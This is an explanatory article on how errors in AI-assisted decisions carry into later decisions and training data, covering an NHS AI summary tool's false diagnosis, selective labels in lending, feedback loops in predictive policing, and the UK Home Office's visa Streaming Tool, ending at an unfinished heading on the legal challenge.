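# Regular re-evaluation of AI-driven decisions, and how errors carry over into later decisions

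## How an AI output becomes the basis for later decisions

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to help decide who gets a loan, a visa or a medical test, and to write the notes on which people base such decisions. Staff file the outputs, other systems take them as input, and developers collect them as training examples for the next version. If an output was wrong, later decisions can repeat the mistake and even appear to confirm it. A common proposal for preventing this is regular re-evaluation. Re-evaluation here means any later check of a decision, a system or its data.

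In 2025, a London man in his mid-twenties was invited to a diabetic eye screening, although he did not have diabetes. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reported that his medical record contained a summary by Annie, an AI tool that processes incoming documents for doctors' practices. The summary listed type 2 diabetes, several medications with doses, and probable angina, and gave the address of a "Health Hospital" in "Health City". The man had gone to hospital around that time with tonsillitis. A member of staff had noticed the errors, but got distracted and saved the original version instead of the corrected one. A representative of the National Health Service (NHS) called this a one-off human error.

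The false entry presumably led to the invitation. *Diabetic eye screening*, the government's guidance, explains that England's screening services receive a monthly extract of data from family doctors' records, based on diabetes codes. Nobody at the screening service needed to see Annie's summary or know it existed. The mistake was discovered because the man had a blood test the next day and the nurse asked about the diagnosis.

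This is an inherited error, meaning an unsound output that later decisions or later training are based on as if it were correct. A regular review would have found it by comparing the record with the hospital's own letter. A yearly check that every invitation matched a diabetes code would have missed it, because the code was in the record.

### Training, labels and retraining

Annie's summary misled people, but a false entry can also cause errors in another AI system that is trained on it. Developers build most decision systems of this kind with machine learning, in which a program finds a rule that fits many past cases, rather than by writing the rules by hand. Each case has features, the facts available at the time of the decision (such as income or years in a job), and a label, the answer attached to the example (such as "repaid" or "defaulted"). Training adjusts the numbers inside the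 model until its predictions match the labels as closely as possible. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) describes how the model then turns a new person's features into a prediction, and a decision rule turns the prediction into an action. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as refusing everyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%.

This procedure cannot distinguish true labels from false ones. The label stands in for the ground truth, meaning what was actually the case. Sometimes it closely matches the ground truth, as when a bank can see whether a borrower repaid. Often, though, the label is an earlier decision, such as a caseworker's refusal or a diagnosis code, and the model learns to reproduce that decision along with any mistake in it.

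Developers also retrain models as new cases come in. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) describes how a case, once its outcome is known, can join the data set that developers use both to retrain the model and to re-evaluate it. If the model's outputs have shaped those new cases, the same error can be in both the training examples and the test.

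### The routes from one output to the next

An AI output most directly becomes the basis for later decisions when it is used as a label. For example, a tool's refusals go into the archive as refusals, or human annotators accept the answers that a model suggests. Similarly, developers train new language models partly on synthetic data, which is text that a model wrote. Repeating this many times can degrade the models, an effect researchers call model collapse.

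An output can also determine which outcomes anyone observes. An applicant a bank refuses never gets the chance to repay, and a patient a tool rates as low-risk may never have the test that would reveal the disease.

Other outputs change the person or the world. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a borrower more interest because a model predicts default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, and the borrower defaults. Research on such effects is called performative prediction.

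In the London case, the AI output reached later decisions more simply, through a file that officials consult. This route needs no machine learning after the initial output, and it is becoming more common in medicine. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a warning from the patient watchdog Healthwatch England about "AI scribes", tools that listen to a consultation and write the note. England's health service uses 27 of them. One turned "null demyelination" (no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage) into demyelination. Another recorded that a doctor had told a patient to continue taking Prozac, when the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it. Healthwatch England, which collected these cases, warned that such errors may persist in the record if the patient does not catch them. The cases show what kinds of error occur, but not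 how often.

Some AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) store notes on past tasks and read them before starting new ones. A wrong conclusion in those notes then becomes a premise of the next task, within hours and without any retraining.

### Five kinds of feedback loop

Some of these routes form a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs affect the data that it, or a successor, later learns from or is judged by. Errors can also carry into later decisions without a loop. In the London case, the false diagnosis reached the screening service, but there is no reported sign that it was later used to train Annie.

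Pagan and colleagues reviewed 24 papers on systems with feedback loops and sorted the loops by the part of the process that the decision alters.

| Loop | What the decision alters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who comes before the system at all | A voice assistant works badly for non-native speakers, who stop using it, so new data come mostly from native speakers |
| Individual | The person's real characteristics | A news recommender shifts readers' opinions through the articles it promotes |
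| Feature | The measured facts that serve as input | A borrower repays an approved loan and their credit score rises |
| ML (machine learning) model | Which cases enter the training or test data | A hiring tool receives data on skill only for the people the firm hired |
| Outcome | The result that later serves as a label | A high-risk rating brings a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely |

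Lending can contain all five types of feedback loop at once. The classification also helps reviewers rule loops out. If a case enters the data whatever the decision was, there is no ML model loop, and a decision that changes an outcome creates a feedback loop only if someone later uses that outcome to train or test a model. So a reviewer has to know where the data go after the decision, and can't learn this from the model's code alone.

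Feedback loops can reduce errors as well as make them worse. Pagan and colleagues simulated a video platform that at first underestimated one group's interest in an item, and the feature loop reduced the error as more accurate information about the users came in. In another simulation, users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble the users who remained. One group began with 504 of the 1,000 users and had 89 after 10,000 steps, and then the numbers settled. A reviewer who arrived at that point would have found steady figures and no sign of a fault. The researchers built these simulations to illustrate the loops, so the results show that such outcomes are possible but not how common they are.

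### Selective labels in lending

The ML model loop also affects the evidence that a reviewer would use. A bank sees repayment only for the loans it approved. Researchers call such data selective labels, meaning that the outcome is known only for cases that an earlier decision let through. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes this as a problem for testing, because the evaluation data come from the same decision system that people hope to improve. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that bail decisions have the same problem, since nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done after release.

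Outcomes can be missing for most of the data. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) gives the 2012 figures for LendingClub, an American online lender. The company received 390,644 applications, rejected 337,277 and turned the other 53,367 into loans, of which 8,644 defaulted. The default rate among borrowers was therefore 16%. Among all applicants, it could have been anywhere from 2%, if everyone rejected would have repaid, to 89%, if none would have. Collecting more records of the same kind does not resolve this uncertainty, because the new records also lack outcomes for rejected applicants.

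An analyst can narrow the range of possible default rates either by finding out what happened to some of the hidden cases or by making an assumption about them. Mansouri's method expresses the assumption as a number, the factor by which the odds of default may differ between accepted and rejected applicants with the same recorded features. Suppose half of the accepted applicants of some type defaulted. With a factor of two, the default rate for rejected applicants of that type lies between one third and two thirds. The analyst cannot get the factor from the data, so has to defend it on other grounds.

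Testing a scoring model only on approved loans can make it look much safer than it is. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) simulated a lender that scores applicants, accepts the most promising, adds their repayment records to its data and retrains the model. About 1.4% of the loans the model would approve appeared to be bad when it was tested on accepted loans, compared with about 21% when it was tested on a representative set of applicants. The simulation made the harsh assumption that only 30% of applicants were good risks, and the gap was smaller in real data from the lender Monedo. Because Monedo had approved some loans at random, the researchers could see how a model did on the true mix of applicants. The actual bad-loan rate was around 24%, and estimates from accepted loans typically missed it by 3.6 percentage points, which is still a costly error for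 a lender that sets its budget by the estimate.

Retraining on the accepted cases can entrench the problem. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small mathematical example in which the model accepts only people with a certain trait, and all of them turn out well. The data for the next round of training then contains no counterexamples, so retraining raises the model's weight on that trait to the highest value allowed.

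### A thousand applications

The simplest case of this difficulty is when the label is the earlier decision itself. Suppose an office has 1,000 past applications, of which 100 deserved refusal. An earlier tool refused those 100 and mistakenly refused 50 others. The office trains a new model on this record, and the model reproduces every decision, including the 50 mistakes.

The new model scores 100% when tested against the record and 95% when tested against the ground truth, where it is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. All 50 errors are wrongful refusals, so a third of the 150 people it refuses should have been accepted.

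A rival model that decides every case correctly would score only 95% in the same test, because it disagrees with the record on the 50 sound applications that were refused. An office that chose the model with the higher score would therefore keep the error. Following up the approved applicants would not reveal it either, because all 850 of them are sound. Repeating these checks every year would give the same results, since a review that checks a model against its own past record cannot find an error that the record already contains. Someone has to examine the refusals using evidence that does not come from the tool, by reopening files or by letting a random comparison group through.

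Real models seldom copy a record exactly. If the 50 mistakes had no pattern, training might average out many of them, but a model would readily learn a mistake that affected everyone from one district. The example describes the worse case, which also matters more to the people refused.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a similar effect in an experiment with human reviewers. Crowdworkers tagged 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing among 20 themes. Five people tagged each excerpt, and a theme counted if three of them chose it. Some worked unaided, while others saw suggestions from the language model GPT-4 and were free to ignore them. The researchers graded GPT-4's tags by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a model misses correct tags or adds wrong ones. The same GPT-4 tags averaged .47 when compared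 with the unaided tags and .79 when compared with the tags of people who had seen its suggestions. One theme, "basing decisions on data", was applied to 4 excerpts without the suggestions and 19 with them.

Tagging was a matter of judgement, so the unaided tags are not ground truth either, and the suggestions may have improved some answers. Specialists might also have resisted the suggestions more. But an analyst who had only the .79 could not have told how much of it reflected accuracy and how much came from comparing GPT-4 with tags that its own suggestions had influenced.

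### Re-evaluation of what, and when

In the London case, re-evaluating the decision would mean reopening the diagnosis and comparing it with the hospital's letter. Re-evaluating the system would mean running Annie on a sample of documents and comparing its summaries with the originals. Re-evaluating the data would mean searching the practice's records for everything Annie had written and checking those entries. None of these replaces the others. Correcting one man's file doesn't help the next patient, and repairing or withdrawing Annie would leave its old entries where the screening service finds them. Searching the records depends on a provenance record, which shows where a piece of data came from. In this case, the entry carried the words "generated by Annie AI", which is how the patient identified it.

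The timing of reviews is a separate choice. Periodic review happens on fixed dates, such as once a year. Triggered review follows an event, such as a complaint, an alarm, a change to the system or, in this case, a nurse's question. Continuous monitoring measures outputs and results throughout a system's use.

A trigger works only if somebody notices a problem, and it is easier to notice a letter sent by mistake than a missing one. *Diabetic eye screening* includes a scenario in which a practice used the wrong codes for a person with diabetes, so the monthly extract left that person out. In another, the service mislaid a doctor's notification, and the patient went without an invitation until a check of the practice's patient list several months later. The check did not depend on a complaint, and it found the patient because the list was independent of the lost notification. Continuous monitoring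 can shorten this kind of delay, but only for the quantities that somebody has chosen to measure.

Much monitoring looks for drift, a change over time in the data a system receives or in how well it performs. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish drift with outside causes, such as an ageing population, from drift caused by a model's own use, as when a triage system alters which patients arrive. Inherited error overlaps with the second kind, but it need not involve any change. Retraining on recent cases is a sensible response to an ageing population, but it may not fix an inherited error, because the recent cases may contain that error. In the example of the 1,000 applications, the refusal rate stays at 15% as long as the model keeps refusing the 50 sound ones. An alarm for changes in that rate would first go off when somebody corrected the mistake and the rate fell to 10%.

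## Predictive policing and the record of crime it produces

Police records have a gap like the one in a lender's data, because officers on patrol can discover crime only in the places they visit. Place-based predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol next. What officers find there goes into the records that the software uses for its next prediction.

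The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) began using PredPol, the best-known system of this kind, in 2011. PredPol marks 500-by-500-foot boxes on a map, and officers visit them when they have no calls to answer. Its algorithm comes from the study of earthquake aftershocks. It assigns each place a background rate of crime, and every recorded crime raises the predicted rate there by an amount that fades with time. It uses the type, place and time of past crimes and no information about individuals.

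Some of the crimes in police records are reported, as when a burglary victim phones the police. Others are discovered, as when a patrol finds someone carrying drugs. The number of discovered crimes depends on where the police patrolled, so the records of these crimes are the ones that can create a feedback loop.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, applied PredPol's published algorithm to police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. For comparison, they estimated drug use without police data by combining a 2011 national health survey with a synthetic population, a computer-generated set of residents that matches the city's demographics. In the 2010 police data, two mostly non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them. Estimated drug use was much more even across the city and mainly followed population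 density.

The researchers then ran the algorithm for every day of 2011 and counted how often it flagged each part of the city. Black residents would have been targeted by police at about twice the rate of white residents, although the survey suggested that both groups used drugs at roughly the same rate. The algorithm only repeated a pattern already in the records, so this first result does not involve a feedback loop.

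To study the loop, Lum and Isaac ran a second simulation, in which police observed 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them. The extra crimes went into the data for the following days. The algorithm's predictions increasingly concentrated on the places it had already targeted.

The 20% was an assumption, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols found more crime, not how much more they find. Critics also objected that PredPol did not predict drug crime, and that people do not always use drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that she and Isaac had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent comparison, and that the result about feedback did not depend on their estimates of where drug crime happens. Her claim about feedback is correct, because the second simulation does not use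 the survey. But the type of crime also matters for the loop, because drug possession seldom has a victim who calls the police, whereas the owner of a stolen car usually reports it.

### Two districts and an urn

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed the long-run behaviour of such a loop mathematically in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*. Their model is an urn of balls that represent recorded crimes, with one colour for each of two districts. Each day, the colour of a randomly drawn ball determines which district the only patrol visits, and the ball goes back into the urn. If the officers discover a crime, another ball of the same colour is added.

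The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime. This is easier in the model than in reality, because officers in the model discover crime at each district's true rate.

Suppose that the two districts have equal crime rates, but that earlier policing left six records for A and four for B. The first four days might go like this:

| Day | Balls (A, B) | Chance that A is drawn | Patrol visits | Crime discovered | Balls afterwards |
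|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6, 4 | 60% | A | Yes | 7, 4 |
| 2 | 7, 4 | 64% | A | No | 7, 4 |
| 3 | 7, 4 | 64% | A | Yes | 8, 4 |
| 4 | 8, 4 | 67% | B | Yes | 8, 5 |

Nothing in this process pulls the split back towards 50%. When A has 60% of the balls, it receives 60% of the patrols on average, and therefore 60% of the discoveries, which is the share it already had. The long-run split depends on luck in the early rounds and on the starting record.

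A's long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution, a curve over values from 0 to 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting numbers. If each district starts with one ball, every split is equally likely. If A starts with 600 and B with 400, A's share ends up between 57% and 63% in about 95% of cases. A larger archive makes the outcome more predictable but no more accurate. If the police chose the district by tossing a coin each day, they would discover crimes in both at the same rate, and the split would approach 50%.

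Now suppose that a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If x is A's current share of the balls, its expected share of the new balls is

0.10x / (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x)).

At x = 50%, this gives 47.6%, which is also A's true share of crime. The record therefore moves towards the true share at first, but it does not stop there. When x reaches 47.6%, A supplies only 45.2% of the new balls. Its share of new balls is always lower than its share of the old ones, so x keeps falling towards zero. In the long run, all the patrols go to B because of a difference of one percentage point.

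Patrols can take a very long time to concentrate in B, however. If the records start out equal and we ignore chance, B's record would have to grow to about 31 billion times its original size before B received 90% of the patrols, because each new ball matters less as the urn fills. Patrols concentrate faster if the crime rates differ more or if the system discards old records, as PredPol does.

Ensign and colleagues simulated both conditions with Lum and Isaac's data. They compared the two areas of Oakland with the most recorded incidents, which had an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug incidents a day. Each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every round. In proportion to its incidents, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share approached 100% over 1,000 simulated days.

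### Correcting for where patrols went

The researchers correct for this by accepting new incidents less often from the district that gets more patrols. After a discovery, the police draw a second ball and record the incident only if that ball's colour differs from the first. If x is the probability of drawing A's colour, a discovery in A enters the record with probability 1 − x, and a discovery in B with probability x.

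Suppose A has 60% of the balls and the police send out 1,000 patrols before updating the record. On average, the numbers would be as follows:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 600 | 400 |
| Crimes discovered | 60 | 44 |
| Share of discoveries kept | 40% | 60% |
| New records | 24 | 26.4 |

The correction lowers A's share of the new records from 58% to 47.6%, its true share of crime. That share would be 47.6% under any other split of patrols too. If x is A's share of patrols, each round adds a ball for A with probability x × 0.10 × (1 − x) and one for B with probability (1 − x) × 0.11 × x. Both contain the factor x(1 − x), so the new records always arrive in the ratio 10 to 11. As they accumulate, they outweigh the starting record, and the split of patrols settles at the true split of crime.

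Ensign and colleagues also tested the correction on PredPol's algorithm, in 300 simulated one-year runs. Without it, the split of patrols varied widely between runs and did not settle at the true rates. The corrected algorithm's split was still noisy but fluctuated around the correct value.

A police department could apply the correction without access to the vendor's code, because it changes only the input data. But the department would need a provenance record showing which crimes patrols had discovered and how likely each patrol had been. Discarding records also wastes evidence, which the department could avoid by keeping every discovery and giving it less weight the more likely the patrol was. This is a standard method for surveys that sample some groups more heavily than others. Neither version helps with a district that has no chance of a patrol, since there are no discoveries to adjust.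 Both versions also fail to correct for what officers do on arrival. If officers search more people in A, they will discover more crime per visit there, and the corrected data will still overstate A's share of crime.

### Crimes that the public reports

Reports from the public weaken the loop considerably, because they arrive from both districts wherever the patrol goes. Suppose that reported and discovered crimes have equal weight in the record, and that people report crime at the true rates of 10% and 11%. A's expected share of the new records is then

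0.10(1 + x) / (0.10(1 + x) + 0.11(2 − x)).

In each bracket, reports contribute 1 and discoveries contribute the district's share of patrols. The split settles at x = 46.4%, where the expression equals x. B receives the other 53.6% of patrols, compared with a correct share of 52.4% and with 100% when only discoveries count. Even if reports made up just a tenth of the weight, B's share would settle at about 62%.

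Ensign and colleagues emphasise that adding reported incidents cannot remove the error entirely, but in the urn model it reduces a runaway feedback loop to a fairly small error. For the two Oakland areas, the same calculation gives the first area 60% of the patrols rather than 57%. In simulations of PredPol itself, the split of patrols was still wrong when the data included many reported incidents.

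The calculation also assumes that people in both districts are equally likely to report a crime. Lum replied to critics that reporting varies between neighbourhoods, so a record made up of reports can also misrepresent crime. The urn correction would not fix this, because it leaves the reports as they are.

### Arrests in the Los Angeles trial

These results all come from models, and there is little field evidence to compare them with. The Markup (2021), a news organisation that analysed PredPol's predictions, noted that independent studies were rare because the companies had not released their raw data. The most useful evidence comes from a randomised trial in three LAPD divisions between November 2011 and January 2013.

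*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compares arrests on days when an algorithm chose where police patrolled with arrests on days when a police analyst did. Each day, one of the two was chosen at random, and officers received a map with 20 boxes to patrol without knowing which had produced it. The trial targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles, and the algorithm used crimes reported to the police.

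They found no significant difference in the racial and ethnic make-up of the people arrested. Total arrests in each division were also about the same. Officers made roughly twice as many arrests inside the boxes on days when the algorithm chose the locations, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar on the algorithm's and analysts' days in two divisions. In the third, the rate was lower on the algorithm's days, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% on the analysts' days.

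This is good evidence that the algorithm did not make arrests more biased than the analysts' maps did. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that the arrests were unbiased, because both methods could have led to the same bias. Two of the three researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had helped develop the algorithm.

The trial was not well suited to detecting a feedback loop either. The two methods took turns in the same divisions, so a crime discovered on one of the algorithm's days could enter the records that analysts used the next day, and a gradual distortion of the records could have affected both methods. Arrests in proportion to crime do not by themselves prevent a feedback loop, since the urn model assumes this proportionality and still produces a runaway loop when discoveries are the only input. The use of reported crime probably protected the Los Angeles system.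 Brantingham and colleagues write that pessimism may be warranted for systems that use arrests or focus on crimes where officers have more discretion.

The trial also suggests that patrols may prevent crime, which the urn model leaves out. At average patrol times, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's boxes and by 3.5% with the analysts', although the estimates were too imprecise to establish that the algorithm did better. If a patrol deters a burglar, there is no burglary to report, and the predicted rate for that box falls. Fybish and Susnjak call this a self-negating loop. More patrols could therefore lower a place's recorded burglary rate while raising its recorded rate of drug possession.

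### The reviews in Los Angeles and Chicago

Official reviews came late in both cities. In Los Angeles, the Police Commission, the civilian body that oversees the police, ordered one in August 2018 after residents and civil liberties groups raised concerns at a public meeting. The commission's Office of the Inspector General published its *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* in March 2019, more than seven years after PredPol was first used there.

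The inspector general could not determine whether PredPol had reduced crime, partly because two systems for logging patrol time recorded different totals. For the Devonshire area, they recorded 3,877 and 901 hours in the same year, and for Harbor, 9 and 373. In January 2019, about 74% of visits to the boxes lasted less than a minute, and the most visited location contained a police building. The department did not compile regular reports on PredPol, and the inspector general recommended that it start doing so and seek independent evaluations.

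Visits this short probably had little effect on residents and gave officers few chances to discover crime. By then, the department used PredPol only for vehicle theft and theft from vehicles, which owners tend to report. So the loop may well have been weak in Los Angeles. But the review did not separate discovered crimes from reported ones, so it could not have detected a loop. Similar reviews might have exposed the conflicting logs years sooner, but they could not have detected a loop either.

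The department soon said it would stop collecting information on the individuals it considered most likely to commit crimes, according to Courthouse News' *LAPD Says It Will Dump Data-Driven Policing Tools*. It kept PredPol, though Government Technology reported that the police chief, Michel Moore, announced changes to the programme seven months after the review, while rejecting the criticism that it unfairly targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods. The department dropped PredPol in April 2020. In a memo quoted by BuzzFeed News, Moore attributed the decision to the pandemic budget crisis, not to activists' concerns.

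From 2012, Chicago's models scored people instead of places, estimating a person's risk of being the victim or the offender in a shooting. The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* came out in January 2020, nearly three months after the police had shut the programme down. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score. Anyone arrested in the previous four years received one, even for a minor non-violent offence, but a gunshot victim with no arrests did not. An arrest could raise the score even if a court later acquitted the person.

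The scores then spread to other decisions. Officers began mentioning them in arrest reports in 2015, and the sheriff's office had access to them. One district commander estimated that about 95% of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the police had identified 16.3% as confirmed members. A high score could also lead to an official warning visit, after which the person might face harsher charges if arrested again. Through the score, an arrest that never led to a conviction could therefore contribute to harsher charges later.

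The RAND Corporation, a research organisation, evaluated the first version of the model, but by the time it published the results the police were already using the fifth. Neither RAND nor the police evaluated versions two to five. People's scores did not change between August 2016 and January 2019, regardless of what they did during that time.

The inspector general recommended continuous evaluation and regular updates for any future programme. Updates would have removed outdated scores but also added new arrests, some of which the scores may have prompted. A separate recommendation, to treat arrests without a conviction differently, would reduce that problem. The inspector general also told the police to delete the old scores from their databases and make sure outside agencies could no longer see them.

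### Police use in 2025 and 2026

Several smaller American departments have also given up PredPol, later renamed Geolitica. Their reasons, collected by NACDL, the national association of criminal defence lawyers, had more to do with usefulness than with feedback loops. The police in Milpitas, California, found the benefit too small to justify the cost, and those in Rio Rancho, New Mexico, said the software gave them no new information.

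Predictive policing remains in use. One speaker at a workshop documented in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) suggested that place-based prediction could become an integral part of general police software. That would make it harder to review or withdraw separately. In September 2026, Techdirt's *predictive policing* page relayed a finding by the news site 404 Media that US Border Patrol units analyse people's financial activity and other data to pick out drivers, whom local police then stop without suspecting them of any specific crime. The results of such stops are subject to the selective labels problem, because they provide no information about the drivers the police let pass.

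AI now also helps write the records. Watford (2026), in *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind*, describes American police departments that increasingly use AI to draft reports and analyse evidence.

The British government announced in January 2026 that it would invest £115 million in PoliceAI, a programme for all 43 police forces in England and Wales, according to Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*. IBTimes UK's *PoliceAI* (2026) reported the June launch of the programme's national hub, intended to speed up investigations and automate administrative work. *Policing and AI*, a page by the academic network SPRITE+, lists predicting crime hotspots among British police pilots and applications.

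*Demand Limits on Police AI*, a petition by the civil liberties organisation Liberty, calls for independent testing before any system is used on the public, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems found to be unsafe or discriminatory. Monitoring of hotspot prediction could detect a feedback loop only if police forces recorded which crimes their patrols had discovered and sent some patrols to places the software had not chosen.

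## The UK visa tool that learned from its own refusals

From 2015 to 2020, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a program called the Streaming Tool to rate visa applications red, amber or green by apparent risk. An official then decided each case. Campaigners alleged that refusals counted as evidence against a nationality and so led to more refusals of people from the same country, a feedback loop like the one in police records.

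Staff updated the tool using intelligence, enforcement data and feedback from the officials who decided cases. It did not learn as a machine learning model does, so any feedback loop depended on staff revising its lists and scores. David Bolt, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, described the tool in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (2017) as a series of yes/no questions that led to a colour. Bolt's *An inspection of the Home Office's Network Consolidation Programme* (2020) described a later version, a database that added up scores. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration "Streaming Tool" before Judicial Review* (2020) likened the tool to reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself by trial and error, but that does not fit Bolt's descriptions.

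### What each colour meant for an application

The scores depended on the applicant's nationality, age, occupation, sponsor, travel history and reason for travel. They also reflected immigration offences and other harms that the Home Office had linked to similar applicants in the previous 12 months.

The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination by nationality, but a minister can authorise officials to examine applications from certain nationalities more rigorously. The list of these nationalities was confidential. According to UK Human Rights Blog, an applicant from a listed country automatically received a red rating. In its response to Bolt's 2020 report, the Home Office described the list as one of several criteria the tool applied in combination.

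The colour affected how long officials spent on an application. Bolt obtained these figures for visit visas at the Croydon office, where the daily targets applied to fully trained staff:

| Rating | Applications, January and February 2017 | Refused | Target number of decisions per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, these targets allow about six minutes for each green application and 18 for each red one. Officials might use the extra time to verify documents, phone an employer or interview a sponsor in the UK.

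The colour also determined when an official needed a manager's approval. Under rules that applied everywhere from April 2017, officials needed approval to grant a red application but generally not to refuse one. They also needed approval to refuse a green application if the checks had found nothing adverse, so following the colour was less work in both cases.

### How refusals could keep a nationality on the list

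UK Human Rights Blog explained that a nationality could get onto the list through a high number of "adverse events", which included overstaying, working without permission and having a visa application refused. If a red rating made refusal more likely, the extra refusals would count as adverse events and help keep the nationality on the list.

Suppose countries X and Y each have 1,000 applicants a year, of whom 200 should be refused. For simplicity, refusals are the only adverse events, and a country with 300 or more goes on the list. One year, a wave of forged bank statements brings X's refusals to 320. The forgeries then stop, but X's applicants now get red ratings, and wary officials refuse 120 sound applications along with the 200 unsound ones. X again has 320 refusals and stays on the list, although its applicants are now no worse than those of Y, which has 200 refusals and stays off.

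The numbers in this example are invented, and the result depends on them. If the red rating led officials to refuse only 50 sound applications, X would have 250 refusals and would leave the list after a year. The strength of the real loop therefore depended on how much the colour rating changed officials' decisions and how much refusals counted towards the list. A country caught in this loop would stay where it was, whereas the patrols in the urn model could become increasingly concentrated.

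The refusal rates at Croydon do not show how much the colour changed decisions. Officials would refuse red applications more often even if they ignored the colour, as long as the tool was any good at identifying risk. They also did not follow the colours mechanically. In early 2017, Croydon granted 72% of red applications for settlement and 63% of amber ones, although red meant higher risk. When Bolt visited in August 2019, staff said they were granting 55% of red applications from African visitors, and he watched an official approve two of them. He was confident that officials did not refuse red applications automatically, but less sure that they considered every green application on its merits, since they granted 99.5% of those from African visitors.

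These observations are evidence against the tool having made the decisions, but the loop can occur even if officials make them. In the example, officials still grant 68% of X's applications. To measure how much the colour rating influenced officials, the Home Office could have hidden it for a random sample of applications and compared the refusal rate with that for similar applications whose rating was visible.

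Some evidence also suggests that refusals affected the ratings. Internal guidance from October 2017, which Bolt quoted, listed "issue rates" (the share of applications granted) and "previous refusals" among the standard building blocks of the system. It warned staff against setting an expected issue rate for each colour, because this could cause unconscious bias. But the quoted passages do not show how much weight a refusal carried, so the size of the effect is unknown.

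### Why regular checks did not settle the matter

The Home Office re-evaluated the tool often. The tool received new risk data every quarter, and Home Office guidance provided for monthly review meetings at every visa office. But in the example, each review would keep X on the list, because the new data would include the refusals that the red ratings had encouraged.

Some checks also judged the tool by how closely decisions matched its ratings. According to the guidance for managers, refusals of green applications should be minimal if staff refined and used the tool properly. In September 2018, an internal review of Indian applications found that officials had granted 65% of those rated red and 88% of those rated amber, and concluded that the criteria "could be tighter". So the Home Office could discover that the tool flagged too many people, but only when officials disagreed with its ratings.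 A sound application that was rated red and then refused would have looked like a success for the tool. Grading GPT-4 against annotators who had seen its suggestions has the same weakness.

Managers mostly reviewed decisions that were unlikely to reveal this kind of error. At Croydon, five managers had to check more than 3,600 visit visa decisions from January and February 2017 that went against the rating, by refusing a green application or granting a red one. They had no specific duty to review the roughly 3,300 refusals of red applications, which agreed with the rating, although general quality checks could include them. Bolt warned that the system overlooked confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that supports what one already believes. He was particularly concerned about green applications that officials granted. When his inspectors disputed certain decisions, managers appeared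 to defend them by pointing to the colour rating.

The Home Office rejected Bolt's recommendation on confirmation bias, replying that officials assessed every application against the immigration rules whatever its colour, and that its new checks included a daily random check and samples from all three colours. Random checks are an improvement because they include refusals that agree with the rating. But a manager who sees the same colour as the official may make the same mistake. The checks also need enough staff. In summer 2018, Croydon's eight available managers could do only "light-touch" reviews of the work of 45 decision-makers. An internal report recommended workshops on decision quality, then a follow-up in February 2019. By April, Bolt had seen no evidence that the workshops or the follow-up had taken place.

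Missing documents made later checks harder. Under the guidance, officials were not to keep supporting documents when they granted a green application, and in other cases they often failed to keep documents they should have kept. Inspectors sampled 409 decisions from Croydon and Istanbul for the 2017 report, and in 81 of them the remaining documents were not enough to confirm that the decision was reasonable.

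Refused visitors could not start a review themselves either. The Home Office offered an administrative review, in which an official checks a refusal for errors, to many applicants abroad but not to visitors. In 2017–18, officials overturned 27% of the 6,470 refusals they reviewed in this way, most of them made in Sheffield. In routine checks in 2017, managers in Sheffield overturned about 4% of decisions. The difference suggests that applicants' requests directed reviewers to mistakes that routine checks seldom found. The 27% rate cannot be applied to all refusals, because people with a strong case are more likely to ask for a review.

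Bolt's inspections focused on how officials used the ratings and could not establish whether the results were fair. Members of Parliament with an interest in Africa had asked whether decisions on African applicants were balanced, and he could not tell them. In 2020, he recommended that the Home Office publish an explanation of the tool and set up an auditable review system for all three colours. The Home Office accepted the recommendation but said it would release no more about the tool's methods and data than ministers had already told Parliament. It argued that disclosure would help people manipulate the system, and that publishing the list of nationalities would harm relations with other countries. Manipulation is plausible for some criteria, such as occupation, but applicants cannot easily change their nationality. In any case, an independent reviewer could have examined the list in confidence.

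### The legal challenge

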